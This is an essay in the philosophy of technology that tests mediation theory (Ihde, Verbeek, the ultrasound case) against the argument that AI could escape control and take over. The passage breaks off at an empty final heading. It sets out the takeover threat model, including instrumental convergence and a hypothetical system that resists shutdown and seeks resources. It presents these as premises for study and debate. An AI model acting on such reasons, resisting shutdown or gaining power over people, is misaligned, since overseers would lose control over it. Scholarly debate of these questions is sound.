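# Mediation theory's case against catastrophic and external-threat pictures of AI

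## What is mediation theory, and which pictures of AI does it reject?

Mediation theory is an approach in the philosophy of technology which holds that technologies help make people who they are by affecting what they notice, what they can do and what they think they ought to do. The American philosopher Don Ihde laid the groundwork from the 1970s onwards, and the Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek later extended Ihde's work to morality. The theory is in tension with the widely discussed idea that future AI systems might escape human control and take power away from humanity. That idea treats people and machines as two separate sides, a division mediation theorists have long argued against, mostly when writing about much simpler devices than AI. One can draw two objections to takeover stories from their work. The stories misdescribe how people and technology relate, and they draw attention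 away from what AI already does to everyday life.

### From Ihde to Verbeek

Ihde started from phenomenology, the study of how the world appears to the person experiencing it. Phenomenologists hold that experience is always of something, such as a bus or rain. They call this directedness intentionality, which here has nothing to do with acting on purpose. Ihde added that a device very often sits between the person and the object. Verbeek (2008), in *Obstetric Ultrasound and the Technological Mediation of Morality*, gives the example of the radio telescope, which detects radiation that no human eye can see. The astronomer has no unaided view to compare with the image, so it makes little sense to ask how much the telescope distorts the original.

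Ihde's approach, which he named postphenomenology, is the study of how particular devices shape the way people experience the world and act in it. According to Ritter's *Technological Mediation without Empirical Borders* (2024), Ihde introduced the name in 1993, after practising the approach for two decades. He replaced the picture of a mind looking out at objects with American pragmatism's picture of an organism coping with its surroundings. He kept phenomenology's attention to the body and to the everyday world that people take for granted. His method was to study concrete technologies and avoid pronouncements about Technology in general.

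That rule put him at odds with his predecessors. Most philosophers who wrote about technology in the twentieth century, including Martin Heidegger and Jacques Ellul, treated it as a single phenomenon and generally judged it harshly, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology*. Ihde distrusted any single verdict on technology, partly because one device can have several stable uses and meanings, which he called multistability.

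Mediation theory is Verbeek's extension of these ideas. It adds that technologies help to shape moral perceptions, choices and values. It rests on a claim Verbeek argued for in his book *What Things Do* (2005), that people and their world each take on their character within the relation between them. The ordinary view is that people and things exist first, and people then use the things. Applied to technology, Verbeek's claim becomes the idea of co-shaping, that humans and technologies each become what they are through their relation. Verbeek borrows an illustration from Gerard de Vries, the history of anaesthesia, in which the standard by which people judged the technique changed as they lived with it. Critics at first condemned anaesthesia on moral and theological grounds, but today a surgeon who operated without it would commit a serious wrong.

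Co-shaping does not imply that people and devices contribute equally, or that the result is good. A technology can still harm people it has helped to shape.

The French thinker Bruno Latour influenced this school but did not belong to it. His actor-network theory describes both people and things as actors. For example, a speed bump slows drivers down much as a police officer would. Verbeek drew on this idea when he described how artefacts steer behaviour. Latour wanted to drop the division between subjects and objects, but Verbeek and his colleague Robert Rosenberger keep it because they want to describe how people experience living with a technology. Latour thought that phenomenologists overemphasized human agency. Ritter largely agrees, and complains that postphenomenologists do not take the autonomy of technology seriously enough.

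### Ihde's four relations

Ihde distinguished four ways a person can relate to the world with or through a device. *Postphenomenological Investigations*, Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of an essay collection, describes them as the backbone of his approach. A drawing program imagined by Rost (2026) in *Co-Disclosing the Computer* can illustrate them with AI. The program runs on a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) and builds its own controls while the user works. In this example, the user is sketching a garden on a tablet.

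In an embodiment relation, a person perceives or acts through a device and stops noticing it. The usual example is a blind person's cane, because the person's attention goes to the pavement at its tip. In Rost's garden, the stylus and tablet also go unnoticed, but this is a weak example because a stylus is hardly AI. A hearing aid that uses machine learning to pick speech out of noise is a better one, because the wearer hears a friend talking and forgets the aid.

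In a hermeneutic relation, a person learns about the world by reading a technology. Someone who looks at a thermometer learns that it is freezing outside without feeling cold. Rost's program has a slider for the seasons, and the user reads from the screen how the flowerbeds would look in autumn.

In what Ihde calls an alterity relation, a person deals with the device itself as a "quasi-other", almost as they would with another person. People have this relation with a cash machine that prompts them for answers, and much more so with a chatbot. When Rost's user draws a pond, for example, the program suggests a water filter without being asked.

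Finally, in a background relation, a technology shapes experience without anyone attending to it, as central heating shapes a day at home. The simulation in the garden program is another example, because it animates ripples on the pond without a command.

These are roles, and one activity can pass through several of them. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) describes this shift in office work. A practised typist writes through the keyboard without noticing it (embodiment), a person who dictates to a voice assistant treats it as a writing partner (alterity), and later systems may recede into the background entirely.

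Alterity covers only part of a takeover story, the part where the machine appears as somebody else. The term "quasi-other" describes how a device appears to the person using it, while takeover stories are mostly about what the device does when nobody is using it. Verbeek found the four relations too few. FutureLearn's *Verbeek's theory of technological mediation*, a course text from the University of Twente, adds three more: fusion, where a device such as a brain implant merges with the body; augmentation, where smart glasses lay a second stream of information over the visible world; and immersion, where surroundings equipped with sensors respond to the people in them, as when a hospital bed registers that a patient has fallen out. Immersion matters here because the influence runs both ways. Ritter objects that in postphenomenologists' diagrams the arrow never points from the technology back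 to the human. His objection is reasonable for Ihde's four relations, but the course text draws immersion with a double arrow.

### The ultrasound scan

Verbeek's best-known case is the ultrasound scan in pregnancy, which he developed with Dutch practice of the 2000s in mind. Clinics there offered every pregnant couple two routine scans. At the first, between weeks ten and twelve, staff dated the fetus and estimated the risk of Down's syndrome from the thickness of the nape of its neck, usually together with a blood test. At the second, in week twenty, they examined the whole body for defects. Dutch law allowed abortion, under certain conditions, until week twenty-four.

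The scanner turns reflected sound into a picture that somebody has to read, so the relation is hermeneutic. On the screen, an eleven-week fetus, which by Verbeek's figures measures about 8.5 centimetres and weighs 30 grams, looks as big as a newborn. It also seems to float in space, because the image leaves out the mother's body. If the sex is visible, the parents can start using a name. Verbeek argues that these features lead people to see the fetus as a separate person and the mother as its environment, possibly a harmful one, so that her habits become something for others to monitor.

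Obstetricians also use measurements from the scan to describe the fetus in medical variables, each linked to a risk of some disease, and this makes the fetus a possible patient. Pregnancy becomes a process that needs professional supervision. A congenital defect, which used to be a misfortune that parents discovered at birth, now counts as suffering that somebody could have prevented.

If an outcome can be prevented, somebody has to decide whether to prevent it. Expecting parents must choose whether to have the test and what to do if the result is bad. Declining the scan is also a choice, and a conspicuous one where nearly everybody accepts. The neck measurement gives only a probability. Certainty requires amniocentesis, a test of the fluid around the fetus, which Verbeek says carries a risk of miscarriage of about 1 in 250. In many cases, he says, that is higher than the risk of Down's syndrome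 that prompted the test. Parents who go ahead accept some chance of losing a healthy child in order to know. Many of them went for the scan to see the baby and never explicitly chose to enter this series of decisions.

According to Verbeek, the scan may encourage abortion by revealing a defect, or discourage it by strengthening the parents' attachment. His evidence on numbers is slight. He cites a newspaper for the claim that the twenty-week scan appears to have led to more abortions for minor defects such as a harelip. His argument doesn't need that claim, because it depends on the position in which the scan places parents, which they cannot escape by declining the scan. Drawing on his own experience as a parent, he writes in *Moralizing Technology* (2011) that ultrasound "had reorganized the relations between our unborn child and ourselves". The journal Public Discourse quotes this passage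 while criticizing his moral analysis.

The parents decide, but the question and the options come to them through the scanner and the clinic's routine. Verbeek concludes that moral intentions belong to humans and technologies in association, with no purely human "prime mover" behind them. On this view, the unit that perceives, decides or acts is a human and a technology taken together, a human-technology hybrid. The parents still have freedom. They can ask only for the due date, get a risk estimate to prepare for a child with health problems, deliberately take every test, or refuse them all. Verbeek later used the term "accompaniment" for this sort of ethical work, carried out from within a technology's development and use.

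### Neutral tools and outside threats

The ultrasound case counts against two familiar pictures of technology. In the first, technology is a neutral tool, good or bad depending on its use, but the scan alters the parents' situation before anyone has used it well or badly. In the second, technology is an intruder. Verbeek finds this picture in calls to pull an emergency brake when a technology threatens society, in Jürgen Habermas's fear that impersonal systems will overrun everyday life, and in Heidegger's advice to keep an inner distance from technical things. All three assume a boundary between people and technologies that ethics must guard. Verbeek thinks there is no such boundary. He writes that ethics "should not try to save humanity from technology" but should look for desirable ways for the two to interact.

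An external-threat framing presents AI as a separate power that confronts humanity from outside. Longo and Kudina (2026), in *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations*, criticize one such account, the metaphor of the algorithm as a "black box". They argue that the metaphor assumes that whatever matters politically is hidden inside the algorithm, and that the algorithm is a "bounded, discrete, and autonomous agent-like thing" that intervenes in people's lives from outside. Together, these assumptions make users look helpless until someone reveals how the algorithm works. Longo and Kudina reply that users already interpret and contest what algorithms do. Ride-share drivers have learned to game Uber's surge pricing without seeing any code. People who ask ChatGPT to describe them correct the result, joke about it and post it for others to judge, and one blogger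 remarked that his portrait "sounded like me without being about me".

Longo and Kudina's argument is persuasive about chatbots that write portraits. It draws on a small set of blog posts, articles and online comments. In the portrait cases, the system answers a request and the user has the last word. They do not discuss AI takeover, and extending their argument to systems that act unasked would need separate justification.

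### The argument for AI takeover

The fear dates back at least to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), in which a country bans all machines because its people believe that machines could keep improving until they replaced humankind. The modern argument shares Butler's worry but does not depend on a race of machines, or on machines being malicious or conscious. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro published an early version of one of its premises in 2008. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave two of the premises their current names in 2012 and made the case at length in *Superintelligence* (2014).

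1. People will probably build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every field, and will let some of these systems pursue goals over long periods with little direction.
2. Intelligence and goals can vary independently. Bostrom's name for this is the orthogonality thesis: almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal.
3. Developers have no reliable way to give a system exactly the goals they intend. They reward good behaviour in training, and a system may behave well in training for the sake of many different goals.
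4. Most goals give a capable system reasons to acquire resources and to avoid shutdown. This is instrumental convergence.
5. A system with a large enough advantage in ability could act on those reasons successfully, over human resistance, and people could not afterwards undo the result.

If all five hold, building such a system carries an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

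Instrumental convergence is the premise that newcomers most often take for science fiction. The computer scientist Stuart Russell explains it with a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee. The robot can't fetch coffee if it is switched off, so the task alone gives it a reason to prevent that, even without a survival instinct. Money, computing power and influence are useful for nearly any task, so systems with very different tasks have a reason to seek them too. But the premise is only about reasons, and a system acts on them only if it plans far enough ahead to find them and nothing in its goals outweighs them. The first premise therefore has to include the pursuit of goals over long periods.

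The orthogonality thesis is the claim that a brilliant system could have a worthless or dangerous goal. It doesn't estimate how likely this is. The argument depends on its third premise to establish the likelihood, so a critic who expects training methods to improve in time can accept the second premise and still reject the conclusion. Defenders of the argument disagree widely about the odds. Some think takeover is likely unless somebody solves the problem of goals first. Others consider it a tail risk, unlikely but very harmful, and think its permanence is reason enough to work on it.

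### Misdescription and distraction

Against this argument the objection from mediation theory comes apart into two claims, and they need different kinds of support.

According to the misdescription claim, takeover stories get the relation between humans and technology wrong because they set an already complete humanity against an already separate machine. To refute the takeover argument, a mediation theorist would have to show that one of its five premises is false or depends on this mistaken picture. The most likely candidates are the first and fourth, which treat an AI system as a unit with its own goals, much like the "agent-like thing" that Longo and Kudina reject. If no premise depends on the picture, the claim only criticizes how people tell the story, and a defender could accept the criticism, reword the argument and keep its conclusion.

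According to the distraction argument, attention to AI catastrophe takes attention away from present harms. Whether this is true does not depend on whether takeover is a real danger, because a warning can displace other concerns or leave them unaffected whether or not it is sound. Testing the argument requires evidence of how journalists, funders and legislators have spent their time and money, which an analysis of human-technology relations cannot provide.

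Verbeek's ultrasound paper comes close to anticipating this second claim, though it is about medicine. He expected many ethicists to ask whether the sound waves might damage the fetus. He thought it at least as important that the scan turns parents into people who must decide about a life, which ethicists would miss if they looked only for physical hazards. He proposed that ethicists address mediation as well as risk. He did not argue that work on one takes away from work on the other, which anyone making the distraction argument about AI has to show.

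## Why did Don Ihde reject both utopian and dystopian accounts of technology?

Ihde rejected both utopian and dystopian accounts because they treat technology as a single force moving in one direction. He thought there were only particular devices, each of which enriches some parts of experience and impoverishes others, and that people in different places use the same device differently. So nobody can predict the future from a device's design. This is a good argument against confident forecasts, but a much weaker reason to worry less about AI, because it also applies to forecasts that all will be well.

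### One force or many devices

In *Tecnologia e o Mundo da Vida*, the Brazilian edition of *Technology and the Lifeworld* (1990), Ihde traces his rejection of both accounts partly to two trips he made in 1982. At a seminar in Bogotá, he found that people regarded science and technology as a single thing that often harmed local values and practices. In South Africa later that year, the main lecture was on technology and utopia, and many technologists there saw technology as a way to leap into the twenty-first century. These trips helped convince him that a philosopher has to study a technology within the culture that adopts it.

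Ihde had in mind two dystopian books that were widely read in the 1960s and 1970s, Ellul's *The Technological Society* and Herbert Marcuse's *One-Dimensional Man*. On Ihde's reading, both authors claimed that calculating, "rational" techniques had taken over all of culture and escaped human control, like the creature in *Frankenstein*. Ellul added that technique had replaced nature as the environment people have to live in. Heidegger's version was more abstract. He thought the essence of modern technology is a way the world appears to us, in which everything, including people, appears as stock available on demand.

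Ihde dedicated *Technics and Praxis* (1979), his first book on technology, to Heidegger's memory. By 2006 he regretted the dedication, partly because Heidegger's analysis gave the same result for every technology. Musical instruments were his favourite counterexample, since a violin doesn't turn anything into a stock of resources. In *Ironic Technics* (2008), he also endorses the computer scientist Jaron Lanier's remark that Heidegger was really describing the heavy industry of his own day. That criticism is less convincing, because computing also depends on mines and power stations.

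Ellul believed the most efficient method drives out the others. Two cases in Ihde's 1990 book count against this. At the factory that made the McCormick reaper, a harvesting machine, skilled craftsmen made the gears until managers split the job into steps that anyone could learn. The new process was slower and more expensive, but the managers kept it until it had broken the union, then went back to the old method with newly trained craftsmen. In the Pacific, European explorers met multihulled boats that could outrun their own ships. The explorers recognized that the boats were better but did not copy them, and Western sailors adopted the design only recently.

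Ihde still thought that machines shape society and that people do not decide everything. Alongside the reaper, he discusses the stirrup, which allowed a medieval rider to charge with a lance and put the horse's weight behind it. Heavier armour, larger horses and an expensive class of knights followed. Ihde accepts that the stirrup changed society and objects only to the usual account's suggestion that its invention made everything else inevitable.

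### What a device amplifies and what it reduces

Ihde argues instead that devices incline people towards some things without determining what they do. He illustrates this with the tools he used for writing. With a dip pen he wrote slowly and began to care about the look of the letters, which inclined him towards a literary style. A typewriter removed the handwriting and was faster, which favoured a style closer to journalism or speech. A word processor made revision so easy that a text never seemed finished. Ihde cites a New York editor who said in 1989 that book manuscripts had doubled in length since word processors arrived. But none of these tools determined how anyone had to write. Orthodox Jewish scribes still copy the Torah with a quill on parchment, while other members of the same communities run electronics businesses.

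Each tool makes one part of writing easier and another part harder. Ihde generalizes this to every device, arguing that it always amplifies some aspects of experience and reduces others. He had already argued in the 1970s that technology is never neutral, meaning that technologies transform experience in use, not that they have inherently good or bad tendencies (Ihde, 1979). He made the same claim about computers in an essay from the same year, *The existential import of computer technology*.

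In 2008 he used the idea to criticize transhumanism, the movement that wants to use technology to take people beyond their current physical and mental limits. His Metanexus essay *H-: Of Which Human Are We Post?* borrows Francis Bacon's term "idols", meaning habits of mind that lead people astray. Ihde's four idols are Paradise, Intelligent Design, the Cyborg and Prediction. He counters the Cyborg idol by describing real prostheses. A person with an artificial leg can't feel that the pavement is hot, but may notice more sharply that it is slippery. Ihde wore digital hearing aids and complained that they could not subdue the noise of a bar or make music sound as he remembered it.

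The idol of Paradise is the hope for amplification without reduction, which Ihde calls magical thinking. His example is the promise of limitless and almost free nuclear power. Its proponents left out the cost of backup safety systems, security, and storing waste for hundreds of thousands of years. Ihde adds that he is not predicting disaster either, since careful planning might make nuclear power less dangerous. Dystopians make the opposite mistake, counting only what a device takes away.

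Ihde also accuses enthusiasts of contradicting themselves, because they want the powers a device gives but also want it to merge with them so completely that they no longer notice it. Max More, one of the founders of modern transhumanism, replied in *H+: True Transhumanism*, also on Metanexus, that this is not a contradiction, since a vaccine comes from outside and becomes part of the body's defences. More is right that people can absorb a technology, but vaccines also have side effects, so his example doesn't refute Ihde's claim about trade-offs.

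The claim that every device has gains and losses doesn't establish how large they are, and this limit matters more for AI. Ihde's own list of failed promises includes asbestos, once praised as an amazing material for roofs and floor tiles. Asbestos resists fire, but its dust kills people, and a sensible verdict on it is not halfway between the enthusiasts and the alarmists. Some of Ihde's successors seem to overlook this when they treat moderation as a merit in itself. In *Editorial for the Topical Collection "Postphenomenology in the Age of AI"*, Mykhailov (2025) introduces seven papers on AI and asks whether AI is a threat or an opportunity. He believes that postphenomenology can provide "a balanced answer without falling into extremes". It may well do so, but someone first has to show that the right answer is not extreme.

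### One network, many uses

Ihde modeled multistability on the Necker cube, a line drawing that most people see as a box whose upper corner flips between near and far. He found other ways of seeing it. If viewers are told that the outline is a hole with an insect in it, the inner lines become the insect's body and legs, and the drawing looks flat. It can also be seen as a cut gem, viewed from above or below. The lines are the same in every case. Ihde thinks technologies behave in a similar way, so that the same device becomes a different technology in another culture.

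The comparison is loose. In a later example, he treats the English longbow and the bow of a mounted archer as variants of one technology. But these are different objects, made differently, so it is unsurprising that people use them differently. The idea is more interesting when the object stays roughly the same and its use changes.

Designers often assume that they can build a technology's purposes and uses into it. In *The Designer Fallacy and Technological Imagination*, Ihde (2008) calls this the designer fallacy, after the intentional fallacy, literary critics' term for the belief that an author's intention settles what a poem means. In practice, materials behave in ways the designer didn't plan, and users have ideas of their own. The Post-it note, for instance, came from a glue that had seemed useless.

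The internet is Ihde's best example of how forecasts fail. In his account, the early network served universities and the military, and its designers left out any central point so that a nuclear attack could not disable it. (This is the popular version, but surviving an attack was the aim of some earlier research, and the people who built the first network mainly wanted to share computers.) As more people gained access, nobody could control how they used it, because the network had no centre. People used it for dating, as the French had already done with Minitel, their national system of home terminals. Paedophiles used it, and police officers posed as other people to trap them. Dissidents could use it against governments.

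Suppose that two people in 1970 understood the network's design perfectly. An optimist might have reasoned that a network without a central authority would set citizens free, while a pessimist might have noted the military funding and expected an instrument of command. Some later evidence would have supported each of them. Ihde grants that the inventor Ray Kurzweil was right, if "almost accidentally", to expect that spreading networks would help to bring down the Soviet Union. But both the optimist and the pessimist would have been wrong to infer what people would do with the network from what it could do, because neither could have predicted uses such as online dating from its design.

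Still, a careful observer could have foreseen that a network with no centre would be hard to police, whoever used it and for whatever purpose. Ihde makes a similar concession about writing tools, saying that when a tool inclines very many users in the same direction, the result becomes nearly predictable at the scale of a whole society. In his preface to the Brazilian edition, he even takes pride in how well the book's predictions have turned out. So multistability makes particular uses hard to foresee, but some broad tendencies can still be predicted.

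### Failed prophecies as evidence

Ihde supports his criticism of the idol of Prediction with a list of failed forecasts. Lord Kelvin declared in 1895 that heavier-than-air flying machines were impossible. An executive of Digital Equipment Corporation saw no reason in 1977 for anyone to want a computer at home. Others promised an atomic car that could go 500,000 miles without refuelling. The Metanexus essay also cites a survey of 1,500 predictions about technology from 1890 to 1940, which the historian David Nye reports in *Technology Matters* (2006). Fewer than a third came true, which Ihde remarks is worse than tossing a penny.

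The comparison with a penny is a mistake, as More objects. Technology can develop in countless ways, not just two like a coin toss, so predicting correctly nearly a third of the time is a good record. Ihde's better point is that the survey covered only whether somebody would invent a thing, and not how people would use it, which is harder to guess.

His list also weakens the case for dismissing AI takeover as a fantasy, because Kelvin and the computer executive were sceptics who said that something would not happen, and it did.

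Ihde's list of failed predictions included one about AI. In 1970 *Life* magazine reported that distinguished computer scientists expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average human within three to fifteen years. Twenty years later Ihde used this against people he called the "fundamentalists" of artificial intelligence. The forecasters were wrong about the date, which is a reason to distrust predicted dates but little evidence about whether such a machine is possible or how it would behave. Most of the other predictions on his list concern products such as cars and building materials, which do not plan. According to the takeover argument, planning is what makes the new systems dangerous, so the predictions about those products are weak evidence against it.

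The same difficulty affects his account of the chess match that Garry Kasparov lost to an IBM computer in 1997. Reporters described it as a contest between man and machine, like the American legend of John Henry, who beat a steam drill in a race and died. Ihde answers that Kasparov played against both the machine and its programmers, because the programmers adjusted the software between games. He concludes that with new technologies "it is not them versus us". This was a fair description in 1997, and Ihde is still right that people write chess programs. But today a program on an ordinary phone can beat the best human players without a programmer's help during the match.

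More's main complaint is that Ihde attacked views that hardly anyone holds. Ihde names only Kurzweil and the computer scientists Hans Moravec and Marvin Minsky, and he discusses none of their works in any detail. Transhumanists had written a great deal about existential risk and the dangers of superintelligent AI, too much in More's view. More also thinks Ihde misunderstands forecasting, which is meant to prepare people for several possible futures. Planners can work through each outcome if only a few are possible, or look for analogies and choose designs that will work in many circumstances if the range is open.

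Ihde rejected both utopian and dystopian accounts of technology, but he still thought philosophers should try to anticipate its effects. Rosenberger (2010), in *Deflating the overblown accounts of technology*, a review of *Ironic Technics*, recalls a dilemma that Ihde described in 1999. History shows that multistable technologies defy prediction, yet designers and the philosophers who work with them have a duty to forecast as well as they can. For this reason, Ihde (2003), in *Postphenomenology*, wanted philosophers to join research and development teams. He compared ethicists who arrive after a technology is in place to an ambulance corps on a battlefield full of wounded. In his essay on transhumanism, he also says he fears "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that are bound to happen eventually in very complex systems because small faults combine in unexpected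 ways.

None of this is reassuring, because if a technology's course is hard to foresee, no one has grounds to be certain either that AI will take over or that it won't. Many people who worry about AI are not certain. Someone who gives takeover a one in twenty chance needs only to show that it is a real possibility. How much weight to give a small chance of an irreversible outcome is a separate question that multistability does not answer.

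The takeover argument also relies less on predicting particular uses than the accounts Ihde criticized. Its premise of instrumental convergence, that most goals give a capable system reasons to gain resources and avoid shutdown, is a claim about what stays constant across different goals. Ihde's method allows such claims. He varied the cube to find what stayed constant, and he believed he had found a constant in technology, that every device both amplifies and reduces. The fact that people will use AI in many ways therefore does not refute the premise. A critic in Ihde's tradition would have to describe variations in which it fails, such as systems that pursue only short tasks and never plan far enough ahead to resist anything.

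### The price of dropping Heidegger's question

Even if technology is not a single force, someone still has to decide which technologies deserve alarm. Ritter argues that postphenomenologists have no good way to decide. They avoid defining technology for fear of turning it back into an autonomous force, so they cannot explain how they choose their cases. The newest devices need not matter most. Nobody can tell which devices change life most deeply before studying them, and politicians are unreliable judges of what society needs. Studying one technology also takes attention from others, so postphenomenologists may miss the important ones if they choose without a guideline.

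*Beyond the means?* (2025), an article from Radboud University in Nijmegen, raises the more basic objection that Ihde and Verbeek undermine their own aim when they reject Heidegger's question about the essence of modern technology. They want to show that technologies shape what people value, as an alternative to the view that technology is a neutral instrument. According to the article, their theory of mediation ends up prolonging the appeal of that instrumental view.

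Imagine that a clinic learns from Verbeek that ultrasound scans force parents into decisions they never sought, and changes its routine to spare them those decisions. The clinic now treats the scan's moral effects as something else to adjust for a purpose, which mediation theory does not supply. Heidegger would have asked whether the underlying problem was the habit of treating everything as adjustable.

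Heidegger's question might not supply a standard either. People can condemn asbestos because it kills, without any view about the essence of technology. But their standard then comes from what they think about illness and death, not from a description of how asbestos changes experience. Ihde had such standards himself. His 1990 book ends with recommendations for conserving the Earth, and in it he also complains that agencies get to set the terms on which their own practices are assessed. These commitments do not follow from his account of human-technology relations.

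Nobody in the school seems to have answered the Nijmegen article directly. The nearest thing to a defence appeared the year before, in *The Activist Potential of Postmodern Phenomenology of Technology* (2024), which presents detailed description as the school's strength because it starts from people's concrete projects and problems. On this view the standards come from the people concerned. Somebody with a hearing aid can say that music sounds worse than it used to, but the approach works less well for harms that are spread over the whole planet or that nobody has experienced yet. Selinger (2008) had already reached a similar verdict in *Normative Judgment and Technoscience*, that Ihde contributes more to moral questions than critics usually admit, but perhaps not enough to deal with ecological catastrophe.

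## Do superintelligence stories misdescribe how humans and AI relate?

Many superintelligence stories do misdescribe the relationship. They present humanity and AI as rivals with separate histories, although people build AI systems, train them on human writing and already arrange their work around them. But the argument that AI could take over does not depend on that picture. Humans and AI can come into conflict even if they have shaped each other, so co-shaping gives us little reason to doubt the danger, though it is a good reason to tell the story differently.

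### What Verbeek has said about AI

Verbeek does not seem to have published anything directly about superintelligence or human extinction, so readers have to derive his objection to takeover stories from his general theory.

The passage that comes closest to addressing this question is in Verbeek's (2008) *De grens van de mens* ("The Limit of the Human"), and it concerns drugs, implants and the genetic selection of embryos. Verbeek distinguishes three ways of thinking about people and technology. Externalists put the two in separate domains, transhumanists expect them to fuse until nobody can tell them apart, and mediation theorists take a position between these views.

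Verbeek classifies both the neutral-tool picture and the fear of unstoppable technology as externalist. Following Latour, he criticizes both for sharing an ideal of purity. On this ideal, people may touch technical objects to use them, but closer contact risks a reversal in which people become the objects and technology develops by its own dynamic, as if it were a subject. Verbeek was thinking of earlier critics of technology, such as Heidegger and the German existentialist Karl Jaspers, but the reversal also describes an AI takeover fairly well.

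Verbeek replies that mediation theory has no place for an autonomous subject at risk of losing that autonomy, or for a self-contained object that becomes threatening once it gets involved with its users. The same passage appears almost word for word in his *Techniek en de grens van de mens*, an earlier version of the essay.

Later in the 2008 essay, Verbeek writes that fear is a poor counsellor and sees little point in concentrating on science-fiction scenarios about an improved successor to *Homo sapiens*, since hardly anyone would welcome them. He was answering Cees Dekker, a biophysicist who opposed embryo selection in the name of human dignity, rather than people who worry about AI. Verbeek's reasoning doesn't carry over to AI, because embryo selection spreads only if parents and doctors want it, whereas according to the takeover argument developers could lose control of a system without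 anyone wanting that.

On 11 September 2018 Verbeek hosted a round table on AI at UNESCO. UN News (2018) opened its report with the worry that AI might become superintelligent and escape human control, which it attributed to some legislators and technologists, not to him. An interview with him followed a day later, UN News' *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), with a title that included the question of whether AI is a danger to mankind. According to the published summary, Verbeek explained how AI was already in common use. In January 2021 the host of the podcast Bridging the Gaps asked him why people usually worry about new technologies, and compared worries about AI with those of ancient Greek philosophers and with early reactions to the printing press.

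By 2025 Verbeek was rector of the University of Amsterdam. In his speech at its anniversary that January, *Wetenschap als verbinding* ("Science as Connection"), he called AI a disruptive technology that increasingly forms the infrastructure of our thinking (Verbeek, 2025). He discussed what students now need to learn, how scientists frame their questions, and how much influence large technology companies have on universities. He did not mention superintelligence or extinction, but both are unlikely topics for a university anniversary speech, so we can't infer much about his views on them.

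### The argument in steps

Put together from Verbeek's general theory, the argument against takeover stories goes like this.

1. Humans and technologies make each other what they are through their relation.
2. A technology can threaten people from outside only if it and they are separate parties to begin with.
3. So no technology, including AI, threatens humanity from outside.
4. Takeover stories present AI as a threat from outside.
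5. So takeover stories rest on a false separation.

Even if superintelligence stories misdescribe how humans and AI relate, AI takeover could still be a real danger, because people can misdescribe a danger and still be right that it exists. For centuries Europeans blamed malaria on bad air from swamps. They were wrong about the air but right that swamps were dangerous, because mosquitoes bred there.

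The five steps form a valid argument only if "outside" has the same meaning throughout. It could mean that AI has an origin and nature independent of people, which co-shaping rules out. Or it could mean that an AI system works against people and they can't stop it. Takeover stories often suggest that AI has an independent origin, but they are frightening because people can't stop the system.

### Made by each other and still opposed

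The claim that humans and technologies make each other has a weak and a strong version. The weak version says that they influence each other over time, which is plainly true of AI. A language model learns from text that people wrote, developers adjust it using people's ratings, and students who use it come to write and study differently. People who fear a takeover can accept all of this, and the takeover argument's premise about training even describes such influence.

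The strong version of the claim is that humans and technologies become what they are only through their relation. In *Expanding mediation theory*, Verbeek writes that mediation is the origin of entities, not an intermediary between them. He was commenting on the philosopher Yoni van den Eede's notion of an "in-between", which might suggest that humans and technologies are already complete when they meet.

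The strong version is plausible for what Verbeek usually discusses, which is people's roles and how they understand themselves. An expectant couple become people who must decide about a pregnancy because the ultrasound scan exists. But they would have had bodies without the scan. Human extinction is the death of human bodies, so a theory of how people acquire their roles has little bearing on it.

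Some people also have almost no relation with AI. The inhabitants of North Sentinel Island in the Indian Ocean refuse contact with outsiders. Bows and canoes have surely shaped their lives, as Verbeek would point out, but chatbots have not. A pandemic that an AI system helped to cause could still kill them. For them, AI would be an outside threat, however entangled it had become with other people's lives. So the claim that humans and AI shape each other is true of some humans much more than of others.

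The claim that an outside threat needs two separate parties has a different weakness, which is that parties who make each other what they are can still harm each other. A woman becomes a mother by having a child, and the child becomes who he is largely through her, yet when he is grown he may rob her. A state likewise gives its citizens a legal status, schools and often a common language, and it would not exist without citizens to pay taxes and staff its offices. Yet many states have killed large numbers of their own citizens. Closeness makes these conflicts worse, because each side knows the other well and has trouble leaving.

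A mediation theorist who objected that parents, children and officials are all people, and AI is not, would bring back the firm division between subjects and objects that Verbeek wants to loosen. The objection also doesn't cover dangerous things that aren't people, such as tumours. A tumour grows from a patient's own cells and feeds on the patient's blood. It has no mind and has never existed separately, but it can be fatal. Doctors would operate on it even though they would describe it as part of the patient.

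Verbeek's position leaves room for such conflicts because he treats humans and technology as inseparable but not indistinguishable, two ideas that are easily confused. They are *inseparable* if neither would be what it is without the other, and *indistinguishable* if nobody could tell which is which. In the 2008 essay he associates the second idea with transhumanism and presents mediation theory as the more moderate view. On the next page, however, he says somewhat inconsistently that mediation theory comes close to the American theorist Donna Haraway's figure of the cyborg, in which one can no longer determine what is human and what is technical. According to Arzroomchilar and Novotný's *Verbeek on the Moral Agency of Artifacts* (2018), by the time of *Moralizing Technology* he had explicitly added that although moral agency belongs to human-technology hybrids, an account of it should still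 recognize the differences between their human and nonhuman elements.

He used the same distinction in his 2025 speech, when he asked his university to distinguish scientific from political questions without separating them. That is good advice, and it assumes that closely connected things can conflict. A scientist wants to keep a discussion open, while a politician needs to close it. If a person and an AI system are also distinct but inseparable, they can conflict too.

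Verbeek's sentence about threats also has less bearing on takeover than it first seems to. In its first half, he denies that there is an autonomous subject who could lose its autonomy, but people who were never completely autonomous still have something to lose. A prisoner's family, job and language shaped him before his arrest, and prison still takes away most of the choices he had. Verbeek himself describes the choices parents still have in the ultrasound clinic, and somebody could take those away too.

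The second half concerns a fear of contamination, in which an object becomes threatening because it gets too involved in its users' lives. In a takeover, by contrast, the system would stop serving its users' purposes and pursue a goal regardless of them. One can agree with Verbeek that pacemakers and glasses aren't sinister and still wonder what happens when a machine no longer needs its users' consent.

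He rejects the idea of autonomous technology on empirical grounds, saying that studies of technology and society have shown that people influence how technology develops. His example is the car, which was at first a piece of sports equipment. Once people reinterpreted it as a vehicle for long distances, they built the roads and services that such journeys need, which allowed them to live far from their work. Home and work then became separate social worlds. People influenced each stage of this process, and the car in turn changed their lives. But a car does not plan, so nobody can infer from its history how much influence people will keep over a system that does.

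### How far writers present AI as an outsider

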